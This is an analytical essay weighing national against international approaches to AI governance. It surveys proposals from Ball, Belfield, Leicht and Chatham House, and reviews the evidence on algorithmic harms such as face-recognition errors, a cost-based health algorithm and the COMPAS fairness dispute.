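Negotiating an international body takes years, and AI may change a great deal in that time. Leicht argues that governments will keep revising their view of AI as it improves. Talks that begin with deepfakes, copyright or jobs may end up focused on misuse and military potential, and the early compromises would then be worth little.

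Leicht's main example, the EU's AI Act, is awkward for the national-first view. The Act began as technical legislation on a marginal issue. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the technical advisers, reopened what the advisers had agreed, and nearly let the law fail. Domestic legislation can clearly suffer from the same problem, although a single parliament has fewer parties to satisfy than 27 countries. Chesterman and Hall, who want a new international agency, point out that AI is also advancing faster than governments can legislate or regulators can hire staff.

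A more suspicious version of the argument is that talk of global bodies gives companies and ministers a respectable excuse to put off a law. Some evidence suggests that companies' enthusiasm for regulation does not last. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months was lobbying against a safety provision the paper describes as minor. Governments therefore have reason to write a company's offer of cooperation into law quickly.

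But this does not show that international talks cause the delay, because lobbying against a provision is a different tactic from asking legislators to wait for a treaty. EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act about a month after the Bletchley summit, so the summit does not seem to have delayed them much.

Governments can also negotiate over an international proposal while continuing to work on national rules. AI executives have offered the G7 a set of international standards, partly because companies want the same rules everywhere. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends accepting the offer with substantial changes, which could include audits of companies' behavior. The delay argument supports passing national laws without waiting for such talks, but it is a poor reason to refuse the talks.

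### Accountability to voters

AI rules create winners and losers. Ball writes that AI may threaten the economic interests of fields such as education, health care, law and the media, and expects all of them to lobby for protection. Ball sees weighing their interests against everyone else's as political work that belongs with elected legislators. Gebru and colleagues, whose politics are very different, also did not want such decisions left to technology leaders or academics. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists and immigrants who encounter automated border controls.

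Voters can remove legislators who handle AI risk badly, a power they don't have over an international panel of scientists. The lack of that power matters more if the panel makes rules than if it only advises.

National elections still leave out many of the people AI affects. Immigrants stopped by an automated border system usually cannot vote in the country that runs it. Someone in Nairobi who uses an American chatbot cannot vote in American elections. Bremmer and colleagues complained that a handful of executives and companies in a few countries were driving AI development, while most of the world, especially the Global South, had been absent from discussions about governing it. The UN gives those countries' governments a seat, although some of those governments do not answer to voters.

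The accountability argument therefore works best for AI used within a country, such as in its schools, workplaces and courts. It is much weaker for a model that a company in one democracy sells worldwide, and it hardly applies to China, whose voters cannot remove the government.

### Something to bring to a negotiation

Ball expects only "narrow windows of opportunity" for international cooperation and therefore wants the United States to have working rules ready. Ball would design them from the start for other countries to adopt. A negotiator could then offer a tested system instead of a plan.

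Leicht provides some support for this. Some people had hoped that the United States would back international governance to spread its own standards and make life easier for American companies. Leicht thinks this is unlikely, partly because the United States has no regulatory standard to export. A domestic standard might give it more reason to negotiate, although Leicht also sees other obstacles, such as Washington's general lack of interest in AI treaties.

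### Ball's private regulators

Schaake and Ball would both start at the national level, but with very different institutions. Ball doubts that a single government regulator could regulate AI well, because it would be slow to adopt new technology and short of money, and every threatened industry would lobby it. Ball also expects companies to be reluctant to share commercial secrets with an agency that might use them in an investigation.

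Under Ball's proposal, a legislature would set up a public commission to license several private regulatory bodies. An AI developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would set safety and security standards and audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (civil liability for injury or damage) when customers misused its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model.

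Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, and every company under that regulator would then lose its legal protection. This gives a careful company a reason to avoid a lax regulator, because a careless rival under the same regulator could cause it to lose its protection. But the penalty would also fall on careful companies, and the commission might hesitate to use it against a regulator that covered several large companies.

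A developer could also decline to join and risk being sued. Ball defends this choice as a test of whether private regulation works better than the present system. Someone who shares Data & Society's distrust of self-regulation would probably find that unacceptable, even though Ball's private regulators would have to show their independence from the industry. Ball also favors private regulators because they can operate across borders more easily than governments can.

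### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield wants more international institutions than either Ball or Schaake, but bases them on domestic regulation. The plan has four institutions, and each develops in phases.

| Institution | Phases |
|---|---|
| Domestic regulation of frontier AI | 1. Risk assessments before large training runs<br>2. Stronger security<br>3. Data center usage reports and audits<br>4. Independent tests before release |
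| International AI Agency | 1. National institutes test new models<br>2. Institutes share data and methods<br>3. Summits agree on safeguards<br>4. Monitoring of compliance<br>5. Trial inspections of data centers |
| Secure Chips Agreement | 1. A registry of the most advanced AI chips<br>2. Custody records and random audits<br>3. Security features built into chips<br>4. No advanced chips for states outside the agency |
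| US-led partnership of allies and companies | 1. Agreement on a pilot project<br>2. The pilot<br>3. Gradual growth in investment<br>4. Absorption of remaining projects<br>5. Agreements with adversaries |

The domestic rules first require companies to provide information, then become stricter as the risks grow. At first, a company would only have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later it would submit a risk assessment, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does, and eventually it might need approval. It would also have to describe its security and, in time, meet set standards. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, the level likely to stop a cybercrime gang. Auditors could check for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond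 in time might be doing work its owner had not reported. In the last phase, regulators could hold back a risky model until its developer had tested it further.

The international agency would grow out of the work of national AI safety institutes. If several institutes agree on the best way to run a test and each adopts it at home, they have created a common standard before any agency exists. The agency would later check whether companies and states were following such standards. Belfield therefore expects the national and international phases to overlap.

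The Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give states an incentive to join, because a country could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if its frontier regulation met the agency's standards. The last institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models. Belfield thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the training to large companies or separate national projects.

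Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, and a new government may repeal the national rules it starts with. Belfield built partly on the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked four months after Belfield finished the paper. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and leave out China, a main competitor.

Ball disagrees with Belfield about chips. Belfield's plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous numbers of scarce chips, and Belfield admits the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed this. Ball notes that some thresholds based on training computation missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main run. Ball would regulate whole companies instead. Ball warns that tighter chip controls give China more reason to build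 its own supply, and that the controls would stop working once it did. Ball calls that outcome inevitable but gives no date for it, while Belfield thinks China is years, if not decades, away. Once countries could buy comparable chips from China, Belfield's agency would lose its main way of attracting members.

### When early rules diverge

The most serious problem with writing national rules first is that countries may choose incompatible ones and then be unwilling to change them. Chesterman and Hall describe the EU, the United States, China, Britain and Singapore as "moving in different directions", even though AI companies, models and harms cross borders. Harris and Deb proposed their interim institution partly to prevent this.

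Rules tend to become harder to change once they are in use. Companies spend money on compliance, regulators hire staff and build procedures around a particular definition, and legislators may not want to reopen a law they struggled to pass. The Carnegie Endowment expected domestic disagreements over AI to spread into global initiatives, as disagreements over the internet had already done, making elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, increasingly contentious. An article in Foreign Affairs (2024) found a "surprising degree of convergence" in the broad aims of American, European and Chinese AI rules, but still expected differences between the legal systems to frustrate cooperation.

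National-first supporters can reply that common rules will be better if countries have tried several versions first. If five countries test models in different ways, negotiators can compare which problems each method found and how much it cost. An international body that wrote the first rules would have to guess at those results. Belfield points out that companies would also push for convergence, since they do not want to give a dozen governments the same information in slightly different forms. And the rules may not need to be identical. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) argues that various international forums are already aligning around shared problems without demanding uniform regulation.

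This reply is persuasive on technical matters, such as how to test a model or report an incident, because a country can adopt a better method without giving up anything it cares about. It is less persuasive where governments want different things. No trial will settle how much state surveillance AI should support, for example, and Schaake observed that differences between democracies and autocracies affect how they approach AI.

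However, creating an international body first would not have removed those differences, which are older than any AI law. Early legislation does add incompatibilities, but they are mostly more tedious ones, such as conflicting definitions, reporting forms and computing thresholds. Legislators can avoid many of them by borrowing each other's definitions and letting an agency revise the technical details, as the AI Act does with its computing threshold.

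## The case against new global bodies, now or at all

Most people who argue about whether national or international action should come first expect countries to build some international body for AI eventually. Others doubt a new body is worth building, or think governments cannot build a useful one under present conditions. Free-market critics and the US government expect global rules to slow innovation. The Brookings authors would rather improve the many forums that already exist. Anton Leicht and a group of researchers at Chatham House think governments will agree on little until a crisis forces them to.

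### Protecting the American lead

McBride and Thierer consider America's lead in AI a key part of its national security, so they see any limit on American companies as a serious drawback. They also doubt that a global agreement would achieve much. Its members would first have to agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI is, and McBride and Thierer cite research suggesting that even people within a single country cannot. Nuclear treaties have the clearer goal of stopping the weapons from spreading. Nuclear inspectors can also look for components that are scarce, bulky or expensive, whereas AI inspectors would probably need to see models, data and code that companies and governments guard closely. Finally, McBride and Thierer expect authoritarian governments to break their promises when it suits them. The United States would then have slowed down while its rivals caught up or overtook it.

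This is a good argument against a treaty that caps AI development without a reliable way to check on China, but a poor one against a panel that only writes reports, because such a panel would not slow anyone down. McBride and Thierer themselves call dialogue between countries on AI safety wise, and object most strongly to binding constraints.

Two of their supporting claims look weaker now than they did in January 2025. They wrote that the high cost of training the best models was "changing rapidly", which would make developers harder to monitor. But OpenAI's chief executive has projected, according to Chatham House, that future frontier models could need $100 billion of capital per training run. Very few organizations could spend that much, or spend it unnoticed, although cheaper models some way behind the frontier would still be hard to track.

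McBride and Thierer also thought AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The US government now seems more worried about what AI can do, at least in cyberattacks. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic said the department had mentioned a risk of the models falling into the wrong hands.

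The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects even to a panel without powers. Jessica Melugin, one of its directors, gave the reasons in *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea* (Fox News, December 2023). Melugin argues that the IPCC politicizes science by letting government representatives shape its final reports, and that its summaries have exaggerated the dangers of climate change. She expects China and the EU to use seats on an AI panel against American companies, and points to the billions of dollars the EU has fined Google, Amazon and Meta. Finally, she argues that markets will adapt better than planners because of what economists call the knowledge problem, in which engineers, users and entrepreneurs each know a little about where AI is going and no committee can gather all of it.

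The politicization objection applies better to the IPCC than to Suleyman and Schmidt's proposed panel, which would have excluded political appointees. The knowledge problem is a more general objection, but it applies to US regulators as much as to an international panel, so anyone who finds it decisive should oppose most AI regulation. Melugin also concedes that lawmakers would benefit from understanding the industry better, and the panel was meant only to provide that understanding.

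A body that advises governments could also lend its authority to bad laws. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* makes this argument against an international agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed, whose experts would advise on fighting misinformation. A president who wanted to punish critics could then say that the agency, not the president, had found their statements false. This seems a fair reason to keep such a body away from judgments about speech, but it applies much less to testing whether a model can help someone write malware.

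### The US government's position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the Trump White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue. But he said the administration wanted to help legislators write a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property, and that it preferred rules for particular sectors and uses.

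The administration repeated the message in June at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He named the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, as bodies where people were trying to develop such governance.

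Thirty-five countries and regions signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at the summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which published the text. Its clause on regulation is much milder than Landau's speech. The signatories support "a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy secure and trusted AI. The National lists the EU and the Netherlands among the members of Pax Silica. Three months later, the European Commission joined a call for mandatory frontier testing published by the Dutch government. Membership in Pax Silica is therefore weak evidence that a government agrees with Landau.

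Pax Silica is a loose form of international cooperation on AI. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the arrangement is nonbinding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The administration seems willing to cooperate with chosen partners on trade and security, but not to let an international body tell American companies what to do.

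Its position at home has shifted during 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models (Fudan University, 2026). In September he dismissed calls for guardrails and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Two weeks later he and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

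By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). But in a speech on November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). The two statements are consistent if "guardrails" means something like the September accord, which companies agreed to, and "regulation" means a law that can punish them.

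So the administration agrees with national-first supporters about who should govern AI, but disagrees with most of them about how strictly. Its refusal matters more than its reasons, because an international inspectorate that the United States will not join cannot inspect most of the companies it would be created for.

### A network instead of a single institution

The Brookings paper supports international governance but calls attempts to consolidate it "premature". It compares the forums that deal with AI to the internet, which has no central governing body. Just as data can take another route when one connection fails, governments that are stuck in one forum can continue their work in another.

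Some who argue against new global bodies use the G7 as their main example. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7's digital ministers study AI. The work passed to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which adopted AI principles in 2019. The G20 then based its own declaration on them. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the G7 issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Forty-nine governments outside the G7 joined a group to support the code, and the OECD built a system for companies to report how they were following it. A small group of similar countries could start quickly, and larger groups could adopt the results without negotiating them from scratch.

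The network is also supposed to find and correct errors. Several bodies work on the same problem in different ways, which the Brookings paper describes as "natural experiments". Other bodies copy the attempts that succeed. When an attempt fails, the damage is limited because nobody depended on it alone. If five safety institutes test a model and one uses a bad method, the other four might notice. A single global institute with the same bad method might mislead every country at once.

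A network of institutions can correct failures only if someone notices them and acts. Unlike a failing business, which runs out of money, a diplomatic forum that achieves nothing can keep meeting for years. The Global Partnership on AI is a mixed example. Brookings recounts that its founders first conceived of it as an international panel on AI like the IPCC, years before Suleyman and Schmidt suggested one. It launched in 2020 with 15 members, and in 2024 it combined its members and experts with the OECD's. This removed the duplication, but it took four years, which is a long time in AI.

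### Strengthening the bodies that exist

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic about the present arrangement but reach a similar conclusion. They call it a weak "regime complex", a set of institutions that each handle part of a problem, with little coordination and no one in charge. All G20 members support fairness in AI, for example, but the EU takes this to require restrictions on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognize ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Fewer than a quarter had since worked with the agency to put the proposed policy tools into practice, and the rest faced no consequences.

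Roberts and colleagues still think reform is more promising than a new agency. An IAEA for AI would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work, in a field with no agreed boundaries. Its mandate could quickly become outdated, and technology companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture it. Several smaller bodies would be more realistic but could divide authority further. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that a single agency would struggle to manage UN members' competing priorities. Even Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the UN's advisory body on AI, did not want an international agency, as Burleigh (2024) reported for Fortune.

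Roberts and colleagues would prefer the UN to provide these institutions with expert advice, but they doubt that it can, so they suggest the OECD as a stopgap. The OECD could publish indicators of good governance, rank countries by AI's economic impact and recommend ways to reduce particular risks. It cannot force governments to follow this advice, but they dislike ranking badly. Since many countries see the OECD as a European club, the G20 could commission the work, as it already has for parts of international tax policy.

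They also want more scrutiny of the organizations that write technical standards. The EU relies on them to fill in parts of the AI Act, including some that are really questions about values. But companies do much of the organizations' work, and strict protections are seldom in the companies' interest. Inviting more civil society groups would probably not fix this, because most lack the money and expertise to argue over technical drafts.

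### Choosing the weakest forum

In a network, governments and companies can turn to another forum when one becomes demanding. Roberts and colleagues point out that at least four international organizations write AI standards, so a company can "forum shop". The Brookings authors acknowledge that companies can exploit differences between national rules, which can start a race to the bottom. Governments can likewise put their effort into the forum with the weakest requirements.

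How serious this problem is depends on what the forum does. If one safety institute publishes a better test for dangerous capabilities, the others can copy it, and a weaker test elsewhere does little harm. But a limit on development only works if the developers who dislike it cannot leave. The network model therefore seems well suited to sharing knowledge but poorly suited to enforcing limits.

A single global body would not entirely solve this either, since states could refuse to join. National law can solve part of it, because once a regulator names the standard a product must meet, a company that wants to sell in that market can no longer pick an easier one. Supporters of networks therefore have a reason to want strong national rules, even though their own proposals are mostly about international forums.

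### Why Leicht expects agreements only after a crisis

Leicht argues that governments will hardly ever agree on international AI rules in advance, however well designed the rules are. He thinks the obstacle is that the main powers do not want an international institution, yet researchers keep looking for a clever one that would satisfy everyone.

The United States has the least to gain. If American politicians decided to restrict AI, they could do most of it through their own state and federal institutions. They might want other things from their allies, such as help with export controls or access to military bases, but not more AI regulation. Leicht also thinks the United States has become unwilling to make even small concessions in return for modest help from its allies.

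China could propose a body instead, but the United States would refuse to join and would distrust any country that did. Smaller countries need American chips and models, so few would risk joining. Both powers would also have to let outsiders examine secret models, training methods and chip purchases. Researchers have made technical progress on verification, but Leicht sees little sign that either government would trust the results.

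That leaves the middle powers, countries with some influence but few frontier developers. Leicht thinks their governments know and care less about AI than the two governments they want to constrain, and have little to bargain with. Their proposals can also look like an attempt to hold back the leaders while the middle powers catch up.

Governments also disagree about how much AI matters, and so about what an agreement is worth. Leicht's evidence is how they reacted to a rule from the end of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced American chips. The rule put India in the second tier and split the EU between tiers. Leicht would have expected threats, counteroffers and emergency meetings, but he saw very little of this and concludes that foreign ministries did not understand what was at stake. That may be right, but the ministries may also have guessed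 that the next president would drop the rule, as Trump did.

The last obstacle, which also underlies the argument for delay, is that governments change their minds about AI faster than they can negotiate. A government might send security officials to the talks, but AI might cause a labor market crisis first. Waiting until everyone understands the technology would avoid this problem, but by then it might be too late.

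Leicht's description of the middle powers looks weaker than it did in 2025. More than 30 countries had signed the call for mandatory frontier testing by mid-October 2026, so a good number of middle powers now care. His point about leverage has held up better, since neither the United States nor China took part.

### Proposals in the drawer

Leicht thinks governments will act once AI causes a problem they cannot ignore. Someone might use AI to create a pathogen or carry out a major cyberattack, or a dangerous system might spread to a rogue state. An AI arms race might become too expensive, or job losses in poor countries might cause mass migration. Leicht expects deals on particular problems, like the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, rather than a general treaty on AI.

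Leaders would probably negotiate such a deal in a hurry, with whatever advisers they could find. Leicht therefore wants researchers to write short proposals now and keep them "in the drawer". Each should use the language of the officials who will need it, whether they work on security or employment. It should also have separable parts, so that leaders can adopt one without the rest, and it should still do some good if only a few countries sign. After a large AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, ministers might want a ready-made text that commits each signatory to share details of the model within a day. That agreement could be useful with only six signatories, whereas a global licensing agency with six members would achieve little.

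Leicht also wants more work on AI policy in countries that may have to mediate or host the talks, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. Their officials will be of little help if they first have to learn what a frontier model is.

### What earlier crises produced

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House share much of this pessimism. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance: How a crisis could lead to global coordination* compares three past crises in more detail.

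The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and experts understood fairly well how it was spreading. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act. Governments turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then strengthened its system for responding to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

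COVID-19 killed far more people than WannaCry or the financial crisis, yet it led to few lasting international institutions. The World Health Organization was already weak and could not enforce anything. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules when it harms the major powers about equally, its cause is clear, and capable institutions with accepted authority already exist. Three cases are too few to establish this firmly, especially as economists still dispute how well the response to the financial crisis worked. But the contrast with COVID-19 suggests that a large disaster may not be enough to produce good rules.

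They recommend that governments, companies and international institutions prepare in six ways:

- Draft modular treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks.
- Give national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and the money to carry it out, and give governments emergency powers with defined triggers and democratic oversight.
- Build technical means of intervention, such as ways to shut a model down or distribute a fix quickly.
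- Prepare to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.
- Set up private channels between governments and between experts, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.
- Improve the sharing of information between AI companies and governments.

The draft treaties closely resemble Leicht's proposals kept in reserve. But Wilkinson and colleagues put more weight on institutions, because in the cases they studied, crises mostly gave power to existing bodies. This partly revives the case for building an international body early. If WannaCry led to so little international action because no one had jurisdiction, an AI body with a small staff and a clear emergency role could be worth having before it is needed. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with the network of national safety institutes, which could host rapid-response teams from allied countries.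 That again requires some countries to have built capable institutes first.

### Hasty agreements and permanent harm

Leaders who negotiate in a crisis may make a bad agreement. Leicht himself cites the Treaty of Versailles, where leaders angry at Germany after the First World War set aside expert advice, with terrible results. Wilkinson and colleagues note that rich countries wrote most of the new financial rules after the 2008 crisis, while poorer countries that were also hurt had little say. An AI agreement that a few governments write in a week could easily repeat these mistakes. Drafting proposals beforehand reduces the danger, but nobody knows which crisis to draft for, and frightened politicians can ignore a good draft.

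Preparation also does nothing about irreversible harm, so a plan that relies on learning from the first disaster is a bad one for risks of this kind. If someone uses AI to make and release a deadly pathogen, an agreement the following month may prevent a second attack, but it will not help the people who died in the first. A company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get the chance to negotiate a response.

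Leicht could accept all of this, because he is forecasting what governments will do. Prevention would be better, but that does not make Washington or Beijing any more willing to sign a treaty. If he is right, though, the case for national rules against irreversible harm is stronger, because a country cannot count on a treaty being in place before a disaster happens.

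## What research and reporting have already shown about harm from AI

The sufficiency argument assumes that research, advocacy and reporting have already documented harm from AI. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued this in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, February 2024), citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

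The evidence behind such lists is uneven. An error in a laboratory test becomes a harm only if someone uses the system, acts on the error and leaves a person worse off. Some researchers have shown all of these steps, and others only some.

### Face analysis and wrongful arrests

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 percent of one existing set of test photographs and 86 percent of another, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decisions about skin type.

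All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8 percent for Microsoft to 34.7 percent for IBM. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8 percent. The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which they did because the European portraits were generally sharper and picture quality might have explained the difference. All of the mistakes Microsoft's program made on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

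This was strong evidence of a defective product, but guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them, and nobody in the study was harmed. In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested identification by running many companies' algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. Many algorithms had this problem, but not all. With good photographs, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although the pattern reversed for several algorithms from China.

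A false positive matters most when police search a large database, because it puts an innocent person on a list of suspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so officers could have caught the software's mistake by watching the video.

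The 2018 error rates are out of date because all three companies released new versions within about seven months. Researchers repeated the test that August and found that the gap between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM's gap had halved, to 16.7 points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, these results do not prove that the audit caused the improvements, but they do show that companies could make them.

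Recognition algorithms have also become much more accurate. In slides with results up to 2026, a NIST researcher describes "broad durable gains" but warns that customers may still be running old software. A police department using a ten-year-old program, for example, would not benefit from the improvement.

In one case, the Federal Trade Commission relied on existing consumer law to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The company had used the technology to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl.

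### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to an algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the people it scored, which outside researchers rarely get. American hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrollment.

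"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients who had been scored by an algorithm used to select people for extra care. Among those whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

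The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It predicted costs well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some had trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, and some had reason to distrust the health system. Patients who needed care but did not get it had lower costs, so the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were.

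Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions to see whether a different target would help. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total costs and 26.7 percent when it was flare-ups of chronic conditions. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

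Optum, the company that sold the algorithm, repeated the analysis and got the same results, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). It worked with the researchers on changes that reduced the bias by 84 percent. But Optum also called their conclusion "misleading", because doctors were supposed to use their own judgment as well. There is little support for this defense in the data, since Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

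This study is among the strongest evidence of algorithmic discrimination, although it covers one hospital and measures who was eligible for help, not how much the help would have improved their health. The study's often-quoted figure of 200 million Americans a year is an industry estimate for all tools of this kind. Researchers have studied the other tools less. For a US government review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) searched through 11,500 citations and found 58 studies that met their criteria.

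A biased algorithm may still be less biased than the people it replaces. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that his team had compared algorithms with human decision makers in health, criminal justice and education, and had found the algorithms biased, but less so than the people. His team had not published these comparisons, so they are hard to assess. A regulator would still want to make the same comparison before banning a tool.

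### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

The best-known journalism on algorithmic harm is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then searched court records for new arrests within two years.

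ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports results for 7,214 defendants and counts a medium or high score as "higher risk". Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants, with 48 percent of those who were arrested again having received a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

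Northpointe replied that the scores were equally accurate for both races. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could interpret a high score in much the same way for either race. The company said a fair test would be expected to produce the difference in errors when two groups have different rearrest rates.

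Both sets of figures were right. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the disagreement was unavoidable. To see why, suppose a tool scores 100 people in each of two groups. In Group A, 50 people will be arrested again, and in Group B, 20 will. In both groups, the tool labels the same share of these people high-risk, and the same share of everyone labeled high-risk is arrested again.

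| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Labeled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labeled high-risk and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Labeled high-risk but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk people arrested again | 60% | 60% |
| Share of rearrested people the tool missed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of people not arrested again who were labeled high-risk | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

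An innocent person in Group A is four times as likely to get the high-risk label because the tool labels more people in a group where more people are arrested, and its mistakes there fall on fewer innocent people.

The tool's designers could try to lower Group A's rate to 10 percent, or 5 people wrongly labeled. If they still caught the same 30 who are arrested again, the label would be right 86 percent of the time in Group A and 60 percent in Group B. A judge would then have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's group. The designers could keep the label right 60 percent of the time in both groups by using it much less often in Group A, but then they would miss more than 40 of the 50 people there who are arrested again.

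Chouldechova's equation covers every case:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that is arrested again. PPV is the share of people labeled high-risk who are arrested again. FPR is the share of people not arrested again who were labeled high-risk, and FNR is the share of rearrested people the tool missed. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In Chouldechova's version of the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

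Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. The only exceptions are when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Their proof also applies to human judges, so the conflict would remain without the software.

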